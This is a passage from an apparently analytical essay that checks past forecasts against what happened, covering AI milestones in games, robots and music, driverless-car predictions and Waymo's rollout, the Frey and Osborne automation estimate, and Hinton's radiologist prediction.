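| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' practice | 2021 | Not shown | EfficientZero came close in 2021 with two hours |
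| Beat the best Go players after a human's number of games | late 2024 | Not shown | No known attempt at that level |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2026 | 2020 | Agent57 |
| Play any computer game like a novice after ten minutes | 2026 | Undecided | Mixed results |

Poker was the first of the 32 milestones to be reached. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat leading professionals, including a former World Series of Poker champion, at six-player Texas hold 'em.

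Both graders in 2023 marked the milestone on all Atari games as unmet, but there is a good case that it was reached early. Alexander described it as beating the best human players. The survey's wording requires only a system that outperforms "professional game testers", whose scores make up most of the usual human benchmark for Atari. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat that benchmark on all 57 games in the standard set. A strict reader could object that Atari made hundreds of other games.

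The four missing results have different explanations. The Angry Birds milestone seems to be unmet mainly because of neglect. The annual contest mentioned in the survey attracts small university teams rather than labs with large budgets. Aiming a catapult in a simple simulated world suits existing methods, since a program can practise with little computing power and see at once how well each shot worked. A top lab could probably have met the standard years ago, so the researchers' forecast may have been right even though nobody has demonstrated a program that meets it.

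DeepMind did make a serious attempt at StarCraft. In 2019 its AlphaStar program ranked above 99.8% of active players, but it wasn't reliably better than the best players, and it got game data through a software interface instead of from video of the screen. DeepMind then moved on to other work. It might have reached the milestone with another year's effort, but this is more doubtful than it is for Angry Birds, because a well-funded team had already tried and not succeeded.

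The other two milestones limit how much the machine may practise. In 2021 the program EfficientZero roughly matched the human benchmark on a set of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each, six times the survey's limit. That benchmark came from experienced players, though, and the milestone requires only beating novices. An attempt to meet the exact standard might well succeed.

Go is much further off. According to the survey, AlphaGo had probably played about a hundred million games against itself, whereas Lee Sedol had played perhaps 50,000 in his life. To meet the milestone, a program would have to learn from about one two-thousandth as many games as AlphaGo did. Few labs have a reason to try, because Go programs are already far stronger than any person, but in this case the lack of a result is probably also a sign that the task is difficult.

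The evidence is mixed on whether recent models can learn new games quickly. According to Planned Obsolescence, Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June Anthropic's Fable model finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, close to a ten-year-old's pace. AI agents did less well at the card game *Slay the Spire 2*. They won six of ten runs at the basic difficulty but none of 21 at a slightly higher one, even with software tuned for the game.

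A human novice after ten minutes of play is a much weaker opponent, and a language model may already know the rules from reading about the game. But the survey's wording was "including difficult ones", and a model that takes several seconds to choose each move will do badly at a fast shooting game.

### Robots

| Milestone | Median date | Reached | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff | late 2021 | Not shown | Robots can fold clothes, but usually slowly |
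| Outrun the fastest people over 5 km of city streets | 2026 | 2026 | Beijing half-marathon |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2026 | Not shown | Small models only |

In Alexander's table, a laundry robot has to match the median employee of a clothing shop, which is quite a low standard compared with the one for running, which is as high as possible. Since 2024 several companies have shown robots folding mixed clothes from a basket, which most earlier machines couldn't do, but these robots have generally been much slower than people who fold shirts for a living. A company may since have matched that pace, but the milestone would still be several years late.

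The running milestone required a robot to beat the fastest people in the world, and it was met on time. The winner of Beijing's first half-marathon for humanoid robots, in April 2025, took two hours and 40 minutes. A year later, a robot from the phone maker Honor steered itself and finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the men's world record. Its pace was about 12 minutes for 5 km, which no person has ever run. The robots had a separate lane and the best human runners weren't there, but it's hard to see how any of those runners could have won.

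The LEGO milestone is difficult because the robot must be able to assemble any set. Robots have put together small models, but a large set can have thousands of pieces, and one misplaced brick early on may ruin the rest. The survey also ruled out specialised hardware, such as a machine built just for gripping bricks. The median forecast was mid-2026, so a demonstration by mid-2027 would still count as on time. The same is true of the subtitled films.

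### Songs and novels

The median forecast was 2026 for a hit song and for a convincing imitation of a named singer, and 2046 for a novel or short story on the *New York Times* best-seller list.

The song only has to be "good enough" to reach the US top 40; it doesn't have to chart. In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", by an AI act called Breaking Rust, reached number one on *Billboard*'s chart of country song downloads. So few people still buy downloads that a few thousand sales can be enough to top that chart. The main chart is far more competitive, and success there depends on fame and marketing as well as on the song. Listeners who hear good AI songs without knowing their origin mostly can't tell that AI made them. These listening comparisons suggest the milestone is within reach, but they don't settle whether it has been met.

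The survey's example of an imitation was a new Taylor Swift song that experienced listeners couldn't tell from a real one. In 2023 an anonymous musician released "Heart on My Sleeve", which convincingly imitated the voices of Drake and the Weeknd, but a person wrote and sang it, and AI only changed the voice. The companies behind the best-known song generators now block requests to copy a named artist because they fear lawsuits. As with Angry Birds, the lack of a demonstration is therefore weak evidence of what the technology can do.

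The same explanation doesn't apply to the novel, since language models can write at any length and nobody stops them. A Planned Obsolescence article that is otherwise positive about AI agents' progress still describes their writing as poor. The forecast date for the milestone is still twenty years away.

### Early, on time and late

The median dates of 28 milestones have passed. If they were good medians, AI should have reached about 14 of those milestones in time. The actual number depends on how strictly one reads the wording:

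| | Reached by the median date | Late or not shown | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable reading | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| Lenient reading | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| Strict reading | 8 | 20 | 0 |

All six undecided cases count under the lenient reading but not under the strict one. The strict reading also excludes the Python, sorting and all-Atari milestones because of the doubts about their wording. It drops the one-year allowance too, which makes translation, image grouping and simple factual questions late.

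If every date were a perfect median and the 28 milestones were independent, the total would fall between 9 and 19 about 96% of the time. The lenient count is just above that range and the strict count is just below it, so a critic could use the same survey to argue that researchers expected too little of AI or too much. The reasonable reading gives exactly the expected number, 14, but with six cases undecided, that agreement is less precise than it looks.

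The four milestones with later forecast dates give clearer evidence that the forecasts were too late, since AI has already reached the two in mathematics, 25 and 40 years early. The Putnam milestone would still count as met under a strict reading.

Using the medians that Grace and colleagues combined from both halves of the sample changes several individual verdicts but gives a similar overall result. Most of the combined medians are later. The one for Go moves from late 2024 to about 2034, so that milestone is no longer late. Only 21 of the combined dates have passed, and AI reached 12 of those milestones in time.

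### Why some kinds moved faster

| Kind of milestone | Total | Reached | Late or overdue | Undecided | Not due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language, code and images | 16 | 11 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Mathematics and physics | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Games | 7 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Robots | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Songs and novels | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Large language models account for at least nine of the sixteen successes, including translation and the Riemann hypothesis. The other seven came from separate work on speech, images, sorting, poker, Atari games and robots that run. Because the nine share a cause, the sixteen successes are closer to eight independent pieces of evidence.

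Mathematics benefited from the same models and from automatic checking of formal proofs. A model can make thousands of attempts and learn from the ones that work, without waiting for a person to mark them. Laundry is harder to practise because a robot has to pick up a real shirt, or a simulated one that behaves much like it, and there is no internet-sized collection of recorded hand movements to start from.

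The researchers had expected the reverse order. They seem to have judged difficulty partly by how few people can do a task. Almost anyone can learn to fold a shirt, while most students who enter the Putnam score close to zero.

They also expected a 15-year gap between AI winning a mathematics contest and doing publishable research, but it was about a year. Todd made a similar mistake in August 2025, when he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 94% by September. He had also thought there might be a larger gap between solving such problems and having new ideas.

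Language models haven't solved the problem of learning from little experience. Six of the 32 milestones tightly limit what the machine may learn from: one bilingual text, subtitled films, one labelled picture, ten minutes of a new game, 20 minutes of an Atari game, or a human's lifetime of Go games. AI has not clearly reached any of them. The models succeed elsewhere by learning from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, which these six milestones were written to rule out.

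## Forecasts of driverless cars

In March 2015 the World Economic Forum asked executives and experts in information technology when driverless cars would equal "10% of all cars on US roads". The average answer was 2026, and 79% of respondents expected it by 2025 (*Deep Shift*, 2015). The actual share in late 2026 is about 0.0015%.

### Who forecast what

Carmakers and developers made many of the best-known forecasts, and they had a clear interest in sounding confident. Some independent specialists were much more cautious.

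| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast | Interested party | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Experts at the IEEE, an engineers' association | Up to 75% of cars on the road by 2040 | Partly | Not due |
| 2012 | Sergey Brin, co-founder of Google | Ordinary people could use one within five years | Yes | Three years late, and at first only in suburbs of Phoenix |
| 2014 | Chairman of Daimler, which makes Mercedes cars | Fully autonomous vehicles could be ready by 2025 | Yes | Missed, unless robotaxis count |
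| 2016 | McKinsey, a consultancy | None on sale before 2020; up to 15% of new cars in 2030 | Advises carmakers | First part right, second not due |
| 2016 | Ford | A car with no steering wheel in a commercial ride service in 2021 | Yes | Missed |
| 2016 | Steven Shladover, University of California, Berkeley | No car able to drive in every situation until 2075 | No | Not due |

McKinsey's forecast had qualifications that a table doesn't show. The World Economic Forum's *How long until we're driving electric cars?* (2016) gives the 15% as an upper limit, to be reached only after companies and regulators had settled the technical and legal problems.

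The Stanford panel that expected driverless transport to be commonplace soon also included someone with a stake in the technology. Astro Teller, one of its 17 members, ran the Google lab where engineers were developing self-driving cars.

The best evidence on company forecasts comes from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who in March 2017 saved a list of about twenty predictions by major executives. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that eighteen had come due by the end of 2025 and none had come true. Brooks saved the list before anyone knew the outcomes, so he couldn't have chosen predictions because they had failed. But he judges strictly, and someone who considers today's robotaxis fully autonomous might count a few of the eighteen as correct.

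In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Brooks (2020), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, recalls that he and the investor Kai-Fu Lee agreed to eat every such car in service at the end of 2020. Tesla had no robotaxis in service by then.

### What is on the road

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs by far the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026) reports more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 15 markets, up from about 50,000 a week in May 2024. Most of the rides are in California. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state regulator figures of 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week.

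Waymo doesn't regularly publish the size of its fleet. In June 2026 it recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). In *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, Herger (2026) adds up figures for each city and gets a total of at least 3,800 cars. His estimate of 4 million rides a month is much less reliable. It assumes Waymo's cars are as busy everywhere as they are around San Francisco, and it is almost twice the monthly total that 500,000 rides a week would give.

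Waymo's American rivals are well behind. Amazon's Zoox covers small areas of a few cities, and in mid-2026 Tesla's taxis still had a human minder on board or in a following car. Tesla has since launched its Cybercab in Austin, and federal safety regulators opened an investigation a day later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

Driverless trucks are at an earlier stage. Aurora began commercial deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025 with nobody in the cab, but within weeks it put an observer back in at the truck maker's request. The researchers surveyed in 2016 gave an even chance that machines would be able to replace truck drivers by 2027. Driverless trucks can now handle selected motorways in the south-west, but they can't yet do all of a truck driver's job.

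### How far from 10%

Brooks's scorecards imply that the United States has about 260 million cars, so 10% would be 26 million. That is about 6,700 times Waymo's fleet of 3,900 robotaxis. If Waymo's rivals had another 3,900 in total, robotaxis would make up about 0.003% of US cars.

Waymo's figures come to about 18 rides per car per day, whereas a private car spends most of the day parked. Even if each robotaxi replaced ten private cars, the share would rise only to 0.015%. Counting cars with driver assistance wouldn't make the forecast correct either, since only a few million Teslas are in use in the US, and their drivers are supposed to keep watching the road.

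Waymo had 1,500 cars in May 2025, so its fleet grew about 2.6-fold in 13 months. If it kept growing that fast, it would reach 26 million cars around 2036. That assumption is generous, because companies rarely sustain such growth once they need millions of vehicles.

### Brooks's predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions because he thought expectations had become irrational. He promised to score them every New Year's Day until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would not happen before a given year.

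| Brooks's prediction | No earlier than | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway lane reserved for driverless cars | 2021 | Right |
| Restricted driverless taxi service in one major US city | 2021 or 2022 | Right |
| Similar services, with cars that people also drive, in 10 major US cities | 2025 | Right |
| A city bans human drivers from a sizeable area | 2027 | Almost certainly right |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Very likely right |
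| Driverless taxi with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in one major US city | 2032 | Probably wrong |

The second row has two dates because he gave 2022 in his 2020 post and 2021 in his 2026 posts. Both dates are consistent with what happened, since the General Motors subsidiary Cruise started charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, at night and only in decent weather.

In his latest scoring, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from mid-2026, Brooks (2026) declares three car predictions correct ahead of time: the 50 cities, the ban on human drivers, and electric cars staying below 30% of US sales until at least 2027. The electric-car prediction is safe because their share of sales was under 8.5% in 2025. The 50-city prediction is a little riskier than he suggests, because he expected Waymo to reach ten cities by the end of 2026 and it is already in 15.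 Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that Waymo lists 15 more as "up next". Those would bring the total to only 30, so Brooks should still be right.

His clearest miss is the taxi with free choice of pick-up and drop-off. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", about eight years before his date. He didn't count it as a plain miss, because remote staff help the cars and Waymo's choice of stopping places is less flexible than a human driver's. But he has now agreed to count services with remote helpers for the 50-city prediction. Under that looser definition, which in fairness he should apply here too, his forecast was too pessimistic.

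An outside judge might also question his prediction that driverless package delivery in part of a major city would not start before 2023. In 2021 the start-up Nuro began delivering Domino's pizzas in Houston by driverless vehicle, though this may not count as package delivery.

Brooks grades his own predictions, and his "no earlier than" format makes it easier for him to be right. Someone who wrote "no earlier than 2100" beside every item in the table would still be right about most of them so far. A prediction with a latest date is harder to get right. Brooks made one when he predicted that human drivers would be banned somewhere by 2031, and he now says that prediction is "in grave danger". He says he was slightly too optimistic overall, although many readers in 2018 thought him far too gloomy.

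### Why it took longer

Ordinary driving turned out to be easier than handling rare events. If something odd happens once every 100,000 miles, a typical American driver will meet it about once in seven years, but a fleet of 3,900 robotaxis each driving 100 miles a day will meet it about four times daily. Thousands of different odd things can happen. In 2025 Brooks had to stand in front of a Waymo three times to stop it squeezing past a delivery truck with a nine-foot load sticking out. A human driver would have seen the problem and turned round.

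Remote staff cover some of these gaps, but many cars can need help at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop and occasionally request confirmation from a person. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but a backlog of requests built up and stationary taxis blocked junctions.

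Developers also have to show that the cars are safe, and deaths are too rare to measure quickly. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND took the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and asked how far a fleet must drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no worse. If *r* is the death rate per mile, the chance of no deaths in *n* miles is e^(−rn). Setting that to 5% gives:

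n = 3.0 ÷ (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. Ten years later, Waymo's had driven 127 million, according to Electrek's *Waymo raises 16 billion round at 126 billion valuation plans expansion* (2026). Less severe crashes are more common, so it takes fewer miles to measure their rate. By Waymo's own count, its cars have 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. Separately, the Los Angeles Times found in federal data that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling.

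Regulators still object to driverless cars that keep making the same dangerous mistake, even if their average safety record is good. Waymo stopped using motorways in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, then resumed after changing its software. In November three of its taxis entered a closed construction site on Route 101 near San Francisco. On 11 November California banned Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's motorways, and the company suspended motorway rides elsewhere too. Its cars have also passed stopped school buses and driven into floods.

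A single accident can put a driverless car company out of business. In October 2023, a Cruise driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. Cruise was not fully open about the accident, and it suspended its service within weeks. In December 2024, General Motors shut down Cruise, which had been the leading service only a short time before.

Cost held the cars back as well. The laser sensor on Google's early cars cost about $75,000, more than most people would pay for a car. A taxi company can spread that cost over thousands of rides, so developers moved from family cars to taxis. Sensors have become much cheaper, but a taxi service also pays for remote staff, cleaners and people to shut doors that passengers have left open. Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other businesses lost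 $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026.

Even cheap, approved driverless cars would take years to spread, because Americans buy only about 16 million new cars a year and keep them for a long time. If 15% of new cars were driverless, McKinsey's upper limit for 2030, it would take almost eleven years to put 26 million of them on the road.

### Two different mistakes

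The World Economic Forum's respondents could have done a similar sum in 2015. The earliest date McKinsey thought likely for driverless cars to go on sale was the start of 2020. Americans would buy about 112 million new cars of all kinds between then and the end of 2026. Almost a quarter of those, from the first day of sales, would have had to be driverless to make up 10% of all cars on the road. The respondents misjudged how quickly driverless cars could spread, and their forecast would probably have failed even if the engineers had met their deadlines.

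The engineers missed their own deadlines mostly because they misjudged the technical problem. Brin forecast five years, but even a small suburban service took eight, and Waymo didn't open to everyone in San Francisco without a waiting list until 2024. A private car that can drive itself almost anywhere unsupervised is overdue and still hasn't arrived. Money and permits can't explain that delay, since no company has shown a car that could do it.

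The slow spread of robotaxis since 2024 is harder to attribute to one cause. Waymo said in February that its new funding would help it enter more than 20 additional cities during 2026, and it has entered about nine. Part of the cause is rollout, since each launch needs vehicles, depots and local approval. But a technical failure led to the motorway ban, and technical failures also account for part of the cost of remote staff.

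Brooks avoided the rollout mistake because he forecast the speed of research and the speed of deployment separately. He correctly predicted that driverless taxis would spread slowly from city to city. His worst error was about what a single taxi in San Francisco would be able to do.

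## Forecasts about jobs, medicine and business

Unlike Brooks, many people who made well-known forecasts about work in the 2010s confused what machines would be able to do with how soon anyone would use them. Readers did too, even when the forecasters had been careful. They most often misread the estimate that 47% of American jobs were at high risk from computers.

### Frey and Osborne's 47%

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the Oxford economist Frey and machine-learning specialist Osborne estimated how easily computers could take over 702 American occupations, which together accounted for 138 million jobs in 2010.

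Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations as automatable (1) or not (0), using official job descriptions and drawing on a workshop at Oxford's engineering department about which tasks machines could do. For each occupation, they asked whether someone could specify its tasks well enough, given plenty of data, for the best computer-controlled equipment of the day to do them. They gave an occupation a 1 only if they thought machines could do all of its tasks, and they labelled only the occupations they felt surest about.

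A statistical model extended the labels to the other 632 occupations. It used nine scores for each one from a US government database, covering dexterity, cramped workspaces, originality, artistic knowledge and social skills such as persuasion. Frey and Osborne chose these because they expected machines to struggle with them for another decade or two. From the labelled jobs the model learned a function *f* of the nine scores, and converted it into a probability:

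P(automatable) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−f))

An *f* of 0 gives 50% and an *f* of 2 gives 88%. Occupations with similar scores get similar probabilities.

Frey and Osborne tested the model a hundred times, each time training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the rest. Given one occupation labelled automatable and another labelled not automatable, it ranked them correctly about 89% of the time. This is good evidence that the labels were consistent, but it doesn't show that they were right, because the model was only predicting the researchers' own opinions. The test also left out the hard cases, which nobody had labelled.

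The model's estimates sometimes contradicted the labels it was trained on. The researchers had labelled waiters as not automatable, but the model gave them a 94% probability of being automatable. More than two million Americans waited tables in 2010, so waiters alone added about one and a half percentage points to the headline figure.

Frey and Osborne classed occupations with a 70% or higher probability of automation as high risk. These occupations accounted for 47% of American jobs, while 19% were at medium risk and 33% at low risk. They wrote that machines could potentially take over the high-risk jobs in "perhaps a decade or two", but that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". The 47% was therefore an estimate of the share of jobs that could technically be automated. But they also wrote that computers were likely to replace the high-probability occupations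 "relatively soon", so they were partly to blame when readers took the figure as a forecast of job losses.

People did misread the 47% figure. *Oops, the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn’t Happen* (2022), from the Washington think tank ITIF, treated it as the share of jobs that technology would probably eliminate within 20 years, and declared it wrong after nine years. An article from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) the same year called it a forecast of a 47% fall in the total number of jobs.

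### What happened to the high-risk jobs

Only the early end of "a decade or two" can be checked, because ten years have passed since 2013 but not twenty. In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) compared the 2013 ratings with changes in American employment from 2019 to 2024. Of the 36 high-risk occupations they matched, 21 shrank, 14 grew and one stayed level.

| Occupation | Rated probability | Change in jobs, 2019–24 |
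|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 99% | −51% |
| Models | 98% | +131% |
| Packaging machine operators | 98% | −2% |
| Switchboard operators | 96% | −47% |
| Forklift and similar drivers | 93% | +28% |
| Technical writers | 89% | +9% |
| Proofreaders | 84% | −33% |
| Dishwashers | 77% | −8% |

The average change was a 3% fall, but this gives small and large occupations equal weight. Without models, an occupation that more than doubled in size, the average fall would be about 6%, the same as in the medium-risk group. Low-risk occupations did better than both groups. The sample is also odd, because Broady and colleagues started from a list of jobs for which Microsoft's Copilot chatbot was especially useful or especially useless. That left out cashiers, waiters and truck drivers, who account for millions of the jobs in the 47%.

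Telemarketing looks like the clearest success for the ratings, but it was already in steep decline. According to the BLS, it lost 37% of its jobs between 1999 and 2009 and 51% between 2008 and 2018. Losing another half in five years suggests that the decline has sped up, though cheap automatic dialling and call-blocking could explain that as well as AI could.

The bureau's article followed 27 occupations that writers on automation had used as examples. Older kinds of computing had had little effect on ten of them, including truck drivers, cleaners and interpreters. Employment in those ten grew 13.9% between 2008 and 2018, twice as fast as employment overall. The number of interpreters rose by 49%, even though machine translation improved greatly in those years.

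The ratings were of some use in predicting which jobs would grow slowly. *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation*, from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reports that employment in the decade after 2012 grew 6% in high-risk occupations and 18% in low-risk ones. Employment grew in every country, and faster in those that had started with more jobs at risk. These findings support Frey and Osborne only indirectly, because the OECD uses its own, stricter measure of risk. Its 2018 estimate put just 10% of American jobs at high risk, according to the New Statesman. Frey told the magazine, seven years after publication, that his study was still "the most methodologically solid prediction out there".

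The study's weakest part is its account of what machines would find hard. Frey and Osborne thought creative work would be safe for decades because, for example, a computer would need a human-sized store of knowledge to make a subtle joke. Language models acquired something like that store from their training text. Broady and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which people rated an early version of ChatGPT's jokes at least as funny as those written by humans. Frey and Osborne also expected computers mostly to assist creative workers such as mathematicians. They were right that robots would struggle in cluttered homes and with oddly shaped objects, which was the more conventional view in 2013.

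### Pew's experts on jobs in 2025

A few months after the Oxford study, the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked a much larger group whether AI and robots would "have displaced more jobs than they have created by 2025". Of the 1,896 people who answered, 48% said yes and 52% said no, according to Pew's *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (2014).

Pew called this a canvassing because it was not a representative survey. It invited more than 12,000 people, including experts from earlier rounds, members of academic mailing lists and subscribers to its own newsletter. Only 19% of respondents described themselves as research scientists and 8% as technology developers or administrators. The largest group, 33%, chose "other". About 84% lived in North America. The result reflects educated opinion among people interested in the internet more than the views of AI researchers or labour economists.

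The 52% who expected no net loss of jobs appear to have been right, but this can't be proved because there is no count of the jobs AI has created or displaced. The United States had about 20 million more payroll jobs in 2025 than when Pew asked the question, and unemployment was between 4% and 5%. If AI destroyed far more jobs than it created, job growth from other causes must have more than made up for the loss. A small net loss from AI, which would make the 48% right, could easily go unnoticed in a growing economy.

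Pew asked for a yes or no rather than a probability, so the near-even split isn't a forecast of 50%. The respondents could all have been certain of their answers. John Markoff, a technology reporter at the *New York Times*, complained that the form had no option for the answer he believed, "too hard to predict".

The respondents' comments are easier to score. Vint Cerf of Google expected search to turn into a dialogue, and it has. He also thought self-driving cars very likely by 2025, which is right if robotaxis count. Stowe Boyd, a technology analyst, expected AI to read X-rays by 2025, with people called in only when the machines disagreed, and that has not happened. Jerry Michalski, a consultant, listed editing among the "safe zones" for human workers, but chatbots are good at it. Christopher Wilkinson, a retired European Union official, thought AI would not affect most people for the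 foreseeable future, which was badly wrong. But he gave a good reason for slow adoption, which was uncertainty about who is liable for a machine's mistakes.

### Audits, boardrooms and pharmacies

The World Economic Forum survey that included the forecast that driverless cars would make up 10% of American traffic also had three forecasts about AI in business. The 816 executives and experts chose from date ranges between "already happened" and more than 20 years away, or "never".

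| Tipping point | Expected by 2025 | Never | Average year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI performs 30% of corporate audits | 75.4% | 5.1% | 2025 | Missed |
| First AI on a corporate board | 45.2% | 30.5% | 2026 | Arguably met |
| First robotic pharmacist in the US | 86.5% | 3.2% | 2021 | Depends on the definition |

The audit forecast failed on any ordinary reading. The big accounting firms use AI to search ledgers for odd entries and to read contracts, and it may help with well over 30% of large companies' audits. But human auditors still plan the work and decide on the final opinion, which the firm signs and can be sued over. Frey and Osborne made a similar mistake when they hand-labelled accountants and auditors as fully automatable. Their model put the probability of automation at 94%.

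The boardroom forecast had arguably already come true when the Forum asked about it. In 2014 a Hong Kong investment firm, Deep Knowledge Ventures, announced that it had put an algorithm called VITAL on its board. This was mostly publicity, since the algorithm had no legal standing as a director. In October 2025 Kazakhstan's state investment fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced an AI board member with a vote. A stricter reading of the forecast would count only an AI that was legally a director. Delaware, where most big American companies are registered, requires directors to be human.

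The average year for this item, 2026, is misleading because the Forum left out everyone who answered "never". Only a minority of all respondents expected an AI to join a board by 2025, compared with about 65% of those who thought it would ever happen. The Forum explained its method in an appendix, but a reader who saw only the timeline would have taken 2026 as the whole group's view.

"Robotic pharmacist" could reasonably mean either a machine that dispenses drugs or one that takes a pharmacist's legal responsibility for checking prescriptions and advising patients. If it means a dispensing machine, the 86.5% forecast something that had already happened, because the University of California, San Francisco opened a hospital pharmacy in which robots picked and packed the pills in 2011, four years before the survey began. If it means a machine with a pharmacist's legal responsibility, they were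 wrong, because none exists yet.

### Hinton and the radiologists

At a machine-learning conference in Toronto in late 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, recalls that Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most. Frey and Osborne, by contrast, had put most healthcare occupations in their low-risk group.

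The first deadline passed in 2021, and the second falls in late 2026. The number of American radiologists enrolled to treat patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, rose from about 31,000 in 2014 to about 36,000 in 2023, according to the Neiman Health Policy Institute. Radiologists earned $571,000 on average in 2025, and demand for them is still growing. Eight years after the remark, The New Republic described the largest shortage of radiologists in history, with some centres months behind on scans.

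Anyone who had followed Hinton's advice would have made the shortage worse. An American radiologist needs ten or eleven years of training after college, so students who entered medical school in 2016 are only now finishing. Acting on a forecast that was a few years too early would therefore have done almost as much damage as acting on one that was completely wrong.

In May 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He also said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His claim that he meant only image analysis doesn't fit well with his advice to stop training radiologists, which made sense only if reading images was nearly the whole job.

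He was more candid in a June 2026 interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). One of the two reasons he gave for having been wrong was that demand for health care is elastic, meaning people use more of it when it gets cheaper. AI helps radiologists read scans faster and at lower cost, so hospitals do more scans instead of employing fewer radiologists.

Hinton had also misunderstood the job. He had pictured a former student with a medical degree who didn't much like people and had found work that consisted only of reading scans. "He was my model for radiologist," Hinton said. Most radiologists also discuss treatment with patients and other doctors, and many carry out procedures such as biopsies.

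A 2013 study of Vancouver hospitals found that radiologists spent about 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI did all of that, a hospital with the same number of patients would still need almost two-thirds of its radiologists. The economist Joshua Gans, who had looked into what radiologists do, was in the audience in 2016. He writes in *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016* that Hinton's prediction was compelling but that his advice didn't obviously follow from it.

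Queues explain better than cheaper scans how radiologists could stay busy as AI saves them time. If AI freed 36% of each radiologist's time, the number of scans would have to rise by 56% to keep everyone busy. If interpretation makes up a fifth of the price of a scan, even free interpretation would cut the price by only 20%, and patients with insurance would barely notice. In RAND's large health insurance experiment, which began in the 1970s, a 10% change in price changed spending by only about 2%. But when patients are already waiting months, a faster radiologist sees more of them whatever the price. An ageing population also needs more scans each year.

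Hinton's technical forecast came closer to the truth than his advice. In MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial with more than 100,000 women, screening with AI support found 29% more cancers than standard reading by two radiologists and cut the scan-reading workload by 44%. But the trial tested AI on only one question about one kind of scan, and radiologists remained in charge. According to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*, one American health system uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology and cardiology, and has found that they make its staff more efficient.

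### AI at work in 2026

Radiology could be unusual, since few professions have such long queues. Across the whole economy, AI has spread widely but is not yet part of most people's daily work. According to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), a quarter of American businesses use it, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that in the third quarter, 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day.

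Pew's respondents were therefore broadly right that AI would be common by the mid-2020s. Its effect on company results is harder to find. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported some effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

Employment data up to 2024 show no general fall in the jobs where chatbots are most useful. Broady and colleagues looked at 38 such occupations, including writing, sales and customer service jobs, and found that employment rose 4% between 2019 and 2024. In 35 occupations where chatbots are least useful, it fell by about 1%. But employment in the 38 occupations dipped slightly in the final year, and the data end before AI agents could do long tasks on their own.

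In a more recent report, which Axios covers in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if its pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from companies not hiring rather than from layoffs, and the report names AI as a possible cause.

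White-collar employment has fallen, but the size of the 1.5 million gap depends on how the trend line is drawn. The years before the pandemic were a long boom with low interest rates, so extending their trend may overstate how many jobs there would otherwise have been. The timing also makes it doubtful that AI is the main cause. In April 2023, ChatGPT was five months old and few companies had built it into their work. Interest rates had just risen sharply, and technology companies were recovering from a hiring spree. AI could well explain more of the gap in 2026 than in 2023, but a national total can't separate its effect from that of other causes.

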